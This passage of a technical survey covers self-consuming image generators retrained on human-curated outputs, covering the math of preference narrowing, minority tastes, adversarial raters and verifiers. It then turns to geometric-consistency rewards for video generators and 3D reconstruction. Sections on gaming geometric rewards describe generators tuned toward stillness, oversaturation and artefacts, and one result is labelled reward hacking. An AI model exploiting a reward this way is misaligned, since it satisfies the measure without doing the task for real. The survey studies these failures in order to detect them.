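Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, added human choice to the loop. Their example is Midjourney, an image service that makes four pictures for each prompt and lets the user enlarge one. JourneyDB, a public collection of images for training, contains only pictures that users enlarged. The model has three steps:

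1. The current generator, with distribution p_t, makes K outputs independently.
2. A person chooses one of them. The probability of choosing output x is proportional to exp(r(x)), which extends the Bradley–Terry rule from two outputs to K.
3. The next generator learns the distribution of the chosen outputs exactly.

Any of the K outputs could be the chosen one, so the probability of x in the next round is K times the probability that a particular output is x and wins. This gives

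p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x), where

H(x) = average of K·exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_{K−1}))].

The average is over K − 1 other outputs drawn from the same generator. H(x) is above 1 if people choose x more often than they would by chance. It is always below K, so when people choose among four pictures, no kind of picture can become more than four times as common in one round.

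As K grows, the sum in the denominator approaches K times the generator's average of exp(r). The update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / E_t[exp(r)],

where E_t is the average over the generator's outputs in round t. Each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(reward) and rescales. After t rounds, p_t(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t·r(x)), which is the closed form of preference tuning with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of choosing thus have the same effect as tuning with β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds the same as β = 0.01, the two ends of the usual range for language models. Nobody has to train a reward model or keep the rejected outputs. A developer who simply collects popular pictures is, in effect, preference-tuning the next generator.

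The same update shows what the loop gives up for higher reward. Write s for exp(r). Then

E_{t+1}[s] = E_t[s²] / E_t[s] = E_t[s] + Var_t[s] / E_t[s].

Each round raises the average of s by an amount proportional to its variance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K, the rise is at least (K − 1)/K · Var_t[s]/s*, where s* is the highest value that the first generator can reach. Because the average can't exceed s*, the gains must shrink to zero, and so must the variance. In the limit, the generator produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

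### Three kinds of goldfish

Suppose that 50% of a generator's goldfish images show the fish half hidden by weed, 30% show it from above, and 20% show it in the centre of a plain background, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. These preferences are mild, since 73% of people would choose the centred fish over the hidden one and 62% would choose it over the fish seen from above.

The table shows the percentages of hidden, overhead and centred fish after different numbers of rounds. In the first two columns of results, the chosen pictures replace all earlier data. The last two assume many candidates per choice and keep some or all of the earlier data.

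| Rounds | Many candidates | Two candidates | Half real data each round | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 1 | 33 / 32 / 35 | 42 / 32 / 26 | 41 / 31 / 28 | 41 / 31 / 28 |
| 5 | 1.5 / 11 / 88 | 13 / 30 / 57 | 35 / 28 / 37 | 27 / 29 / 44 |
| 10 | 0.01 / 1 / 99 | 1 / 13 / 86 | 34 / 27 / 38 | 20 / 26 / 54 |

With many candidates, the centred fish makes up almost 88% of pictures after five rounds and 99% after ten. The hidden fish, originally the most common, has fallen to about one picture in 9,000. With two candidates, ten rounds have roughly the same effect as five rounds with many candidates, in line with the factor (K − 1)/K, which is 1/2 for K = 2.

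Real data limits the decline. If half of each round's training data is a fresh sample of the original pictures, the update is

p_{t+1}(x) = ½ p₀(x) + ½ p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / E_t[exp(r)].

The last term can't be negative, so no kind can fall below half its original share, which here means 25%, 15% and 10%. The shares of hidden and overhead fish settle well above these limits, at about 34% and 27%. Even an endless loop ends up not far from the result of a single round without real data.

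If a fraction f of each round's data is real, every kind of example keeps at least f times its original share, unless it is too rare to appear in the real sample.

Keeping all the data works less well with curation than without it. Suppose each round adds as many chosen pictures as there were real ones at the start. After ten rounds, real pictures make up only one eleventh of the total, and the centred fish has 54%. Curation pushes the same way every round, whereas random errors partly cancel. Round i changes the mixture by an amount proportional to 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the centred fish would approach 100%, though very slowly. To prevent this, an engineer has to keep real data at a fixed share of the collection, which means adding more real data as the collection grows.

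### The same effect in an image generator

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on a generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, it made 50,000 images, and simulated choices based on a reward determined which 2,500 were used for retraining. When the reward was five times the probability a classifier gave that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only images of aeroplanes after ten rounds.

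Their other experiment is closer to everyday filtering. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the category. Nobody had expressed a preference for any category, but the proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. An engineer who keeps only the images that a classifier labels with high confidence could cause the same imbalance without noticing it in the average score.

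When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly equal. The average reward rose for a few rounds and then stabilised.

These runs used small images and an automatic reward in place of people. They show that selection can narrow a generator's output when the experimenter knows the reward, but they do not measure how strong human preferences are in real collections.

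### Several tastes at once

So far, everyone has had the same reward function. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let two groups take turns. A share q of the choices follows reward r₁, and the rest follow r₂. With many candidates, the update is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [q·exp(r₁(x))/E_t[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q)·exp(r₂(x))/E_t[exp(r₂)]].

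Using a separate denominator for each group's choices protects variety. When the first group's favourites become rare, its denominator, the average of exp(r₁), falls, so each remaining favourite gets a larger boost. A single reward averaged over everyone removes this protection, and the outputs with the highest average score come to dominate.

The proof assumes that each group's near-favourites form a separate region and that outputs outside both regions lose ground in every round. It also requires many candidates and a generator that fits the choices exactly. Let Δ be the smallest drop in reward when a group has to accept the other group's favourites. Ignoring a small tolerance in the definition of "near-favourite", and taking the same Δ for both groups, the first group's favourites settle at a share between

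(q − e^(−Δ))/(1 − e^(−Δ)) and q/(1 − e^(−Δ)).

If the groups are equal, the range is 47% to 53% when Δ = 3 and 21% to 79% when Δ = 1. A minority needs strong preferences to be sure of surviving, and a group that makes only 10% of the choices has that guarantee only if Δ is above 2.3. If the groups' tastes are far enough apart, the final shares approach q and 1 − q. Falahati and colleagues show that this outcome is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains between parties.

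Showing each user few candidates is much worse for minorities. Suppose 10% of users want a kind of picture that has become rare, with share a. If each user sees four pictures, at most a fraction 4a of the sets contain one of this kind, so the minority's choices of such pictures make up at most 0.4a of all choices. If the other users almost never choose them, the pictures' share falls by more than half in every round. Under these conditions, when each user sees K pictures, a group with very distinct tastes must make more than 1/K of all choices to keep a rare favourite from disappearing, or more than 25% when K is 4.

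Falahati and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, with each preference favouring one category. In the table, the effective number of categories is e raised to the entropy of the category shares. It is 10 when all ten categories are equally common.

| Preferences | Effective number of categories | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 10:90 | 1.0 | 90.1 |
| Two, split 30:70 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
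| Two, split 40:60 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split 50:50 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Five, equal | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Balanced preferences preserved more variety. But with a 30:70 split, the minority's category almost disappeared, although the theory for well-separated tastes predicts a share of about 30%. A limited number of candidates and imperfect training may both have contributed. A mixed population therefore doesn't guarantee a varied generator, and all these loops still lost categories that nobody preferred.

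*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) treats differences between raters as random variation around a common reward. In that model, data from a fixed reference distribution again keeps the loop stable.

### Raters with hostile aims

A competitor could pay people to choose bad pictures on a rival's site. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the choices follow a hostile reward r̃. With s̃ for exp(r̃) and many candidates, the average changes to

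E_{t+1}[s] = E_t[s] + (1 − φ)·Var_t[s]/E_t[s] + φ·Cov_t[s, s̃]/E_t[s̃].

Attackers' choices do no lasting harm to the average if their scores rise and fall with the users' scores. If the two tend to move in opposite directions (a negative covariance), progress can stall or reverse. In the goldfish example, attackers whose scores are the exact opposite of the users' (1, 0.5 and 0) would have to make about 56% of the choices to lower the average in the first round.

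An attacker who selects which choices to corrupt may need to corrupt fewer of them. Wei and Zhang gave simulated users a fixed order of preference among the CIFAR-10 categories and let an attack flip 20% of the comparisons. With random flips, the generator still produced a fair number of images from the favourite categories, though the results varied widely between runs. When the attack chose the flips to make the covariance as negative as possible, the generator produced mostly images from the least popular categories. The attacker needs a good estimate of the users' preferences, which Wei and Zhang assume it can get from its own customers.

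Adding real images brought the categories back towards their original proportions, but not towards the users' favourites. A company that wants to please its users would still consider the attack successful, but the original proportions may be exactly what an engineer needs to train a downstream model on varied data.

### Tastes that follow the generator

People who see thousands of pictures of centred goldfish may come to expect them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents users' taste as a direction in a space of picture features. After each round, this direction moves a little towards the average features of the generator's latest outputs.

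Without real data, the outputs with the highest reward take over from any starting mixture that includes them, provided users' preferences stay fixed. If preferences drift, any kind of output can take over if it starts with enough of an advantage in both the generator and the users' taste. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% within 20 rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead.

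With 90% real data in each round, both starting points led to nearly equal categories. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to a single outcome. Their proof doesn't give a practical estimate of how much is enough, because its condition is far stricter than the experiments suggest is necessary. The condition depends on τ, which measures how sharply users discriminate between outputs. The proof allows less than 0.3% curated data at τ = 1, and less than one part in a billion at τ = 5, the value used in the experiments.

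The researchers also ask which real data to add. The loop already supplies popular categories, so the real data can concentrate on the others. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and lorries each to keep a share of at least 8%, and assigned higher collection costs to these categories. A mixture with 50% evenly distributed real data left all four below the target, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When their method chose the real data to favour these four, their shares were 8.4% to 11.3% with only 33% real data, at a cost about 7% higher than that of the 50% mixture. An even mixture with 80% real data also met the target, but cost 60% more than the 50% mixture.

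### Generators that train on each other

A generator trained on web data also learns from its competitors' output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two generators that exchange data and whose users have different preferences. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, one group of users preferred warm colours and the other preferred cool ones. Each generator trained on half real and half curated images. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the data of the generator whose users preferred warm colours, raising its curated share to 60%.

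This made the warm generator's images warmer as long as no more than 30% of its generated training data came from the cool generator. When that share was larger, the additional curated images could make the warm generator's images less warm. Some of the additional images reflected the other group's taste, and changes in each generator also affected its own later training through the other's output. More human selection can therefore make a generator worse even at pleasing its own users.

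The paper also gives a small numerical example in which selection backfires although every chosen example points in the right direction. The example is weak evidence because deviations from its equilibrium grow by a factor of about 1.6 every two rounds, so retraining would never reach it, whereas the CIFAR-10 runs did settle.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend the analysis to any number of generators but leave out curation. Whether errors die out depends on how strongly each generator reacts to changes in its training data and on which generators train on which others' output. A single strong feedback cycle can make the whole network unstable.

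Exchanging data also makes generators more alike. Suppose half of each generator's data is its own real data, the other half comes equally from all the generators, and each generator fits its mixture exactly. Each generator's average features are then halfway between those of its own real data and those of the whole network. This halves the differences between generators, so the variance between them falls to a quarter. In experiments with four image generators trained on different CIFAR-10 categories, more generated data and closer links generally reduced the differences. Generators that trained only on their own output remained different, though partly because they made different errors.

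A buyer who combines data from several generators may get less variety than expected, because developers may have trained the generators on each other's outputs. The coverage of the combined data is a better guide to its variety than the number of generators.

### Selecting by a correctness check

A program can check some outputs, for example by running generated code against tests or comparing a maths answer with a known solution. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that developers need such verification to use generated data on a large scale, and that an imperfect verifier may be enough.

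Under the formulas for curation, a perfect check for correctness removes the wrong outputs in the first round. It gives every correct output the same score, so later rounds don't favour any of them. If three methods of solving a problem are always correct and start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they keep those shares, apart from chance losses in finite samples. Selection by appeal would keep increasing the share of whichever method people liked best.

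Checks make mistakes, and some matter more than others over many rounds. Suppose 40% of a generator's solutions are wrong, and the check passes 95% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. After one round of retraining on the solutions that pass, about 7% are wrong, and after two, less than 1%. But this assumes that all wrong solutions are equally likely to pass. A kind of wrong solution that always passes would become more common along with the right ones.

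A check can also narrow the data by rejecting unusual solutions that are correct. Suppose two correct methods start out equally common, and the check passes 95% of solutions by the familiar method but only 80% by the unusual one, perhaps because it parses the notation incorrectly. After ten rounds, only about 15% of solutions use the unusual method. The CIFAR-10 experiment with confidence as the reward illustrates the same fault in a classifier that accepts only images it recognises with high confidence. An engineer should therefore measure how often a check wrongly rejects each kind of correct output, as well as its overall accuracy.

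Pictures often can't be checked completely. A person can confirm that a picture shows a goldfish, which keeps the label accurate, but they have to be told to accept every recognisable goldfish, however ugly. If they pick the best of four, the loop is again selecting pictures by appeal.

### How closely the web resembles these loops

Parts of the loop, such as JourneyDB, already exist. According to Ferbach and colleagues, LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, already contained generated pictures when they wrote. LAION-Aesthetics includes generated pictures selected by a reward model that was trained on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, mostly from rich Western countries.

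But few real generators meet the conditions for rapid narrowing. In most of the examples above that end in one kind of output, each round replaces all earlier data with outputs chosen from the latest generator. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that web training sets have instead grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and mix real with generated text. Users also choose outputs for many reasons and often edit them before posting. If each new generation of a model takes several months to develop, ten rounds would take years. Developers also filter, deduplicate and reweight web data, so the mix used in training may differ greatly from the mix on the web.

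The theory fits some in-house pipelines better. A developer can generate pictures, retrain on those that a reward model scores highest, and repeat this within days, using the same reward model and no new real data. This is close to the original assumptions of a fixed reward and complete replacement of the training data. A reward model can also compare far more than four candidates.

To apply the theory to a web collection, a developer would need to know what share of it is generated, how people selected the generated part and how strong their preferences were. Generated pictures and texts usually have no reliable label, so a developer can't maintain a fixed share of real data by adding recent web pages. It is safer to preserve a collection of known origin, draw a fixed share of every round's training data from it, and measure coverage against a part of it that no generator has trained on.

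## Reconstructing 3D scenes from generated images and video

Reconstructing a 3D scene from generated images depends more on the images' geometric consistency than on their variety. Researchers can measure this consistency directly, and some now train video generators to improve it.

### From frames to a 3D model

A common pipeline has four steps.

1. A video generator produces a clip in which the camera moves through a scene, such as a kitchen.
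2. A matching program finds the same physical point, such as the corner of a table, in several frames.
3. From many such matches, *structure-from-motion* software works out the camera's position and direction in each frame (its *pose*) and where the points lie in space. COLMAP is a standard program for this.
4. Another program fits a 3D model to the frames and poses. Many engineers use *Gaussian splatting*, which represents the scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until their renderings match the frames.

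Newer pipelines replace the matching and pose steps with a *geometry foundation model*, a network such as VGGT or Depth Anything 3 that predicts depth and camera poses directly from the frames.

3D reconstruction infers depth from how far points shift between frames. If a camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at depth Z shifts by f·b/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and a movement of 10 cm, a table corner 2 metres away shifts by 25 pixels. A generator might draw that shift correctly between the first two frames, then shift the corner by a further 50 pixels when the camera moves another 10 cm. Each frame would show an ordinary table, but the first pair would put the corner 2 metres away and the second pair would put it 1 metre away, so no stationary table could fit all three frames.

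Reconstruction software such as COLMAP may discard a few points that are inconsistent between frames, but if there are many, it may recover the wrong camera poses. *FixAnything* (Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan, 2026) gives an example from a generator that cleans up videos rendered from incomplete 3D models. The generator added a tree-like structure that looked plausible in each frame but changed position and shape between frames. COLMAP tracked the structure as if it were solid and got the poses wrong.

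Doubled surfaces appear when frames place the same surface in different positions. In *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views*, Höllein and Nießner (2026) turned the frames of generated videos into clouds of 3D points and found several misaligned copies of the same surfaces. When they fitted ordinary 3D models to these videos, new viewpoints showed blurred textures and fragments floating in mid-air.

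### The epipolar constraint

One test of consistency doesn't require knowing any depths. A point in one image could lie anywhere along a ray from the camera. A second camera sees that ray as a line, called the *epipolar line*, and the matching point must lie on it. If x = (u, v, 1) is the point in the first image and x′ = (u′, v′, 1) is its match in the second, the constraint is

x′ᵀFx = 0,

where F, the *fundamental matrix*, is a 3 × 3 matrix that depends only on the two cameras. The *Sampson distance* measures how badly a match violates the constraint:

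S = (x′ᵀFx)² / (‖∇ₓ(x′ᵀFx)‖² + ‖∇ₓ′(x′ᵀFx)‖²).

The denominator converts the violation into squared pixels. For a camera that moves exactly sideways, x′ᵀFx is v − v′, the difference in height between the two points. Each gradient then has length 1, so S = (v − v′)²/2. A match that shifts only horizontally scores 0, and one that also shifts 4 pixels vertically scores 16/2 = 8. This is the smallest sum of squared corrections that would make the match valid, since moving each point 2 pixels towards the other's height gives 2² + 2² = 8.

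The test can't detect an error along the line. The table corner that moved 50 pixels instead of 25 stayed at the same height, so it scores 0 in both pairs of frames.

*Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues, 2025) turns this distance into a score for a whole video. The method samples frames at regular intervals, matches points between neighbouring frames with SIFT (a classic hand-designed method), and estimates F from the matches while ignoring outliers. The score is the average Sampson distance. Even real videos of static scenes don't score 0, because matching is imprecise. In one comparison, the median was 5.2 for real videos, 7.4 for the more consistent generated videos and 18.9 for the less consistent ones. The scale depends on the implementation, and typical values elsewhere in the paper are below 0.2, so only scores from the same table are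 comparable.

### Testing more than matched points

*Reprojection error* tests all the sampled frames together. In *VideoGPA*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) take ten frames from a video and use VGGT to predict each frame's depth and camera pose. They combine the pixels into one cloud of coloured points, render the cloud from each of the ten poses and compare the renderings with the original frames. A doubled table would raise the error, because the extra copy would cover things that should be visible. But the score depends on VGGT's predictions, which may be wrong for unusual scenes.

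*MEt3R* compares pairs of frames. A network estimates the 3D structure that the two frames share and uses it to warp one frame to the other's viewpoint. The score is the remaining difference in visual features, so lower is better. MEt3R covers whole surfaces, including places where SIFT would find nothing to match.

*Pose accuracy* is closest to what a reconstruction program needs, but measuring it requires a known camera path. Vuong and colleagues know the path because they render the damaged video themselves. They run COLMAP on the cleaned video and compare the recovered poses with the true ones. They report AUC@5°, the area under the curve of accuracy against permitted error, up to 5°. An error of 1° scores 80% of the maximum, an error of 2.5° scores half, and anything above 5° scores zero.

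### Training generators on geometric scores

Developers can use any of these scores in place of human judgement. Kupyn et al., Du et al. and Vuong et al. each did this with DPO, pairing more consistent videos with less consistent ones that the generator had made from the same input.

The three groups differ mainly in how they chose the pairs. Kupyn and colleagues made three videos for each of 54,000 prompts or starting images, all of static scenes with a moving camera. They dropped near-static videos and pairs with similar scores. Du and colleagues needed only about 2,500 pairs. They took the best and worst of three videos, required a gap of at least 0.05 in reprojection error, and rejected pairs in which even the better video was poor. Vuong and colleagues made five versions of each of 1,000 scenes and kept pairs whose AUC differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

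Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlow*, designed a reward that also works for scenes with moving objects. For each pair of neighbouring frames, they:

1. measure how every pixel moves, using an optical-flow network
2. predict depth and camera poses with Depth Anything 3, and calculate how every pixel would move if only the camera had moved
3. compare the two movements, and also the predicted depths
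4. warp the earlier frame along the measured movement and check that its visual features match those of the later frame.

A passing car's motion doesn't match the camera-only prediction, but the car can still score well in the last step if it keeps looking like the same car. Ackermann and colleagues generated groups of four videos during training, rather than preparing pairs in advance, and reinforced the videos that scored above their group's average.

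The table compares each tuned generator with the same generator before geometric tuning. The Sampson and MEt3R figures are errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Geometry, before → after | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Kupyn and colleagues | Sampson 0.190 → 0.131 | Aesthetic score 0.541 → 0.551 |
| Du and colleagues, text to video | Sampson 0.584 → 0.548 | Preferred to the original in 60% of comparisons by a reward model |
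| Ackermann and colleagues, simple static scenes | MEt3R 5.648 → 3.209; Sampson 2.153 → 1.096 | Aesthetic score 0.582 → 0.589 over all scenes |
| Vuong and colleagues | AUC@5° 61.12 → 68.32 | Slightly closer to real images |

Geometric tuning didn't make the videos less attractive, and people noticed the improvement in consistency. In Kupyn and colleagues' study, annotators labelled 54.1% of the videos as consistent before tuning and 71.8% after. In a blind study by Du and colleagues, 25 participants chose the best of four videos made from the same starting image. VideoGPA received 53.5% of the votes, and a generator tuned on Sampson distance received 22.4%.

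Ordinary further training on suitable videos worked less well than preference tuning. Du and colleagues trained their text-to-video generator on about 20,000 real clips, and its Sampson error rose from 0.584 to 0.719. A similar control by Ackermann and colleagues also made geometry worse. Kupyn and colleagues had more success training only on the winning videos from their pairs, which lowered the error to 0.161, compared with 0.127 for DPO in the same test. This suggests that training on consistent videos can help, but that the comparison with inconsistent ones seems to add a further benefit.

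Tuning improved 3D reconstruction less than the drop in Sampson error suggests. Kupyn and colleagues fitted Gaussian splats to 80% of each video's frames and used them to predict the rest. Tuning raised the accuracy of the predicted frames from 22.32 to 23.13 decibels, or about 17% less squared error, while the Sampson error fell by 31%. When the generator started from an image instead of text, tuning lowered the Sampson error from 0.215 to 0.197. Accuracy also fell, from 21.08 to 20.99 decibels, although two other measures of image similarity improved.

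Gains may also fail to carry over to new prompts. Ackermann and colleagues tested a released version of VideoGPA on four prompt sets of their own. Its MEt3R and Sampson errors were slightly higher than its base model's on three sets and slightly lower on the fourth. Du and colleagues had trained this version for only 1,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for their main models, so these results may understate what the method can do.

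### What tuning on human judgement does to geometry

A comparison by Kupyn and colleagues comes close to testing whether tuning a generator on human judgement makes its videos less geometrically consistent than those of its base model. They tuned the same generator with different scores for choosing the preferred videos, including the motion-quality score of VideoReward, a reward model trained on human ratings of videos.

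| Score used to choose preferred videos | Sampson error after tuning |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.190 |
| VideoReward motion quality | 0.179 |
| MEt3R | 0.176 |
| Sampson distance | 0.170 or 0.131 |

Tuning on predicted human judgement was associated with slightly better geometry, which suggests that such tuning does no harm but mostly leaves existing errors in place. The evidence is weak, because the base model's figure comes from a different table and the comparisons between scores used only part of the training data. The paper also gives two values for its own method, 0.170 in the table and 0.131 in the text. If the higher value is correct, tuning on the geometric score has hardly any advantage over tuning on predicted human judgement.

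The choice of reward also matters. Jitter and warping reduce motion quality, so raters who judge motion are indirectly judging geometry to some extent. A reward for attractive single frames wouldn't encourage the generator to keep geometry consistent between frames, and this experiment doesn't show what effect that reward would have.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a related test in which Gemini, a general AI model, judged consistency. Training on Gemini's ratings lowered the Sampson error from 5.453 to 4.412 and MEt3R from 8.212 to 7.260. Training on their geometric reward lowered them to 2.709 and 4.594. Gemini is not a model of human preference, but the result has the same pattern, in which training on an overall judgement of the video improves geometry somewhat, but much less than training on a measurement of geometry.

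In the image experiments described earlier, classifiers tended to perform worse when trained on sets that scored higher on appeal. Appeal and usefulness conflict less for video geometry, because many geometric faults are also ugly. An appeal score still can't replace a geometric test, since a reward model can give a high score to a video that no reconstruction program could use.

### Ways to game a geometric reward

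The easiest way to make a video consistent is to stop the camera. A video that repeats one frame has no Sampson error, no reprojection error beyond that of the rendering, and a perfect GeoFlow reward, but it contains no information about depth. Slowing the camera also helps if drawing errors shrink along with the movement. A match that should shift 40 pixels sideways but also drifts 4 pixels vertically has a Sampson error of 8. At half the speed, with half the drift, the error falls to 2, although the drift is still a tenth of the sideways movement.

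Ackermann and colleagues' experiments show that consistency can be closely linked to stillness. The table gives average pixel movement between frames for several versions of their reward.

| Reward | MEt3R | Sampson error | Movement in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.212 | 5.453 | 6.9 |
| Movement and depth only | 6.791 | 3.829 | 5.8 |
| Full reward | 4.594 | 2.709 | 2.6 |
| Visual features only | 4.283 | 2.345 | 1.9 |
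| Full reward with a different depth model | 3.423 | 1.609 | 1.8 |

Every step towards better consistency came with less movement. Ackermann and colleagues argue that much of the lost movement was only drifting textures and wobbling backgrounds, which also count as movement. When they asked Gemini to rate how dynamic the videos were while ignoring such faults, the tuned generator scored higher than the original. These faults probably account for part of the drop, but they also acknowledge a direct trade-off between rigidity and natural motion at the most consistent settings. Comparing videos with the same camera movement would show how much of the gain in consistency comes from better geometry.

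Kupyn and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards frames for differing over time. Without it, a standard motion score fell from 0.751 to 0.627. With a weight of 0.001, the score was 0.710 and the Sampson error hardly changed. A weight of 0.1 raised the score to 0.860, but the Sampson error returned to 0.192, about its level before tuning. Du and colleagues instead removed static videos from their training pairs, and average movement rose slightly after tuning. Static videos are less of a concern for Vuong and colleagues, because a static video would not reproduce the known camera path.

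Tuning can also exploit weaknesses other than the reward for stillness. When Kupyn and colleagues matched points with a learned optical-flow model, tuning favoured oversaturated scenes. Another learned matcher missed the damage in damaged frames because it found its points in the clean parts. They got better results with SIFT, but Du and colleagues show that corrupted videos can still pass the Sampson test, because frozen or textureless regions produce few contradictory matches.

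Kupyn and colleagues also tried a training method that doesn't keep the generator close to its reference model. It cut the Sampson error to 0.068, the lowest in the comparison, but filled the videos with strong artefacts. VideoReward still rated these videos above those from the base model 64.5% of the time, so geometric and appeal scores can both fail to detect the same problem.

An engineer should therefore test a tuned generator with a measure that was not used in its training and that makes different mistakes from the one that was. Du and colleagues trained with VGGT and evaluated with Depth Anything 3 to avoid circularity. But in a separate test on more than 3,000 groups of videos, the two networks ranked every group identically, so scores from one are hardly an independent check on the other.

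### Repairing the reconstruction instead

Höllein and Nießner argue that video generators can't be perfectly consistent, and leave the generator unchanged. Their method lets each frame bend until it fits the others:

1. Depth Anything 3 turns every frame into a cloud of 3D points.
2. The method adds the frames one at a time, starting from the first. For each new frame it adjusts the camera pose and also lets individual points move, so that surfaces, colours and matched points line up with the model so far. A penalty keeps neighbouring points moving together.
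3. It then adjusts all the frames jointly, which makes surfaces thinner and sharper.
4. When it fits Gaussian splats, it bends the finished scene back into each frame's distorted shape before comparing the rendering with that frame.

Without the last step, the splats would have to match frames that still contradict each other, and fitting the splats would undo the alignment. In a test on four scenes, removing that step lowered a score for stable appearance from 86.88 to 55.16. Moving each frame without bending it gave a score of 64.93.

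Höllein and Nießner compared their method with other reconstruction programs on videos from seven generators, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Their method scored 79.29 for 3D consistency, compared with 69.66 for the best alternative, and 86.59 for stable appearance, compared with 71.62. Its renderings scored 46.56 for image quality and the original videos scored 47.39, so the repair removed little sharpness. These scores show that the scene is internally consistent, which is enough for a game or a virtual tour, but not that its proportions are right. The alignment starts from the first frame, so a room that is too narrow there may stay too narrow.

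Smooth deformation can only correct misplaced objects. If the camera turns away from a chair and a sofa is there when it turns back, no deformation can make the two views agree. Höllein and Nießner list objects that appear, vanish or change as a limitation, and suggest that detecting and excluding the affected frames might help.

### Preference rewards when the 3D object is fixed

Text-to-3D systems avoid contradictory frames in another way. In *score distillation*, the system starts with a rough 3D object and renders it from random angles. It uses an image generator to work out how each rendering should change to better match the prompt, then adjusts the object accordingly. All renderings come from one object, so they satisfy the epipolar constraint automatically.

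A Sampson distance of 0 is necessary but not sufficient for a sensible object. The image generator evaluates one view at a time, and a dog's face looks right in each view, so the system may put a face on every side of the dog. In *SweetDreamer*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced most such inconsistencies to misplaced shapes rather than wrong colours. They trained an image generator on about 270,000 3D objects to produce maps of where each visible surface point lies, given the camera's viewpoint. People judged more than 85% of the resulting objects consistent, compared with about 30% for many earlier methods.

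*Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adds human preference to this process. At each step, the method adds two different samples of noise to the same rendering, denoises both with the image generator, and uses the reward model HPSv2.1 to select the better result. It then updates the 3D object so that its rendering is closer to that result. The method builds on MVDream, a generator trained to produce several matching views at once. This encourages consistent geometry, as does rendering every view from the same object.

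On 40 difficult prompts, the method raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.20 to 0.23 and ImageReward, a preference score not used in the optimisation, from −0.63 to −0.25. Participants in a 24-person study, who judged structure as well as appearance, preferred it to MVDream and two other methods. More aggressive optimisation of the negative prompt, which describes what to avoid, raised HPSv2.1 to 0.24 but lowered ImageReward to −0.49, a typical case of reward hacking.

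These results make it plausible that preference rewards and good geometry can coexist when something else enforces the geometry. But people's approval of an object's structure is weaker evidence than a geometric measurement. The results also don't transfer directly to video generators, which have no underlying 3D object to keep the frames consistent.

### Whether to fix the generator or the reconstruction

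Before changing the generator or the reconstruction program, an engineer can run the program on real footage with a similar camera path. If reconstruction fails there too, the generator is probably not the main problem.

With a closed generator, tuning is usually impossible, so the engineer has to repair the reconstruction or choose a different generator. With an open one, the choice between tuning and repair depends partly on the number of scenes. Kupyn and colleagues used about 1,980 GPU-hours to generate training videos and another 192 for tuning. Höllein and Nießner's alignment takes about 25 minutes for 50 frames on the same type of GPU. Based on computing time alone, tuning would become the more efficient option after roughly 5,200 scenes. This figure is only a rough guide because the two methods don't produce equally good results, and Du and colleagues' smaller set of pairs suggests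 that tuning could take much less computing time.

The kind of error can determine whether to tune the generator or repair its output during reconstruction, regardless of cost. Repair during reconstruction suits surfaces that drift by a few centimetres. Objects that appear or vanish require a better generator, or at least the removal of the affected frames. Tuning is also the better option if the downstream model uses the video directly, as some robot controllers do, because there is then no reconstruction step in which to repair errors.

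A tuned generator can also be combined with alignment. The tuning leaves smaller errors for the alignment to compensate for, and the alignment doesn't depend on how the generator was trained. Engineers can best judge the combination by renderings from viewpoints well away from the original camera path, where doubled surfaces and floating fragments are easiest to see.

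## Using generated video to train and guide robots

A robot can learn from generated video, or plan with it, without any 3D reconstruction. For this to work, the video has to show what each action would really do, including when a grasp would fail. Geometric rewards do not ensure this, because a cup that rises on its own can still look solid from every angle.

### Three uses of a video world model

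A robot's *policy* is the program that uses camera images and an instruction, such as "click the bell", to choose the robot's actions. Engineers use world models to train and test policies and to help them plan.

For training, the world model generates videos of the robot doing a task. The videos don't include the motor commands behind the movements, so a second network, an *inverse dynamics model*, estimates the commands from the frames. The policy then trains on the pairs of images and commands. If a video shows an impossible movement, the estimated commands may be useless on a real robot.

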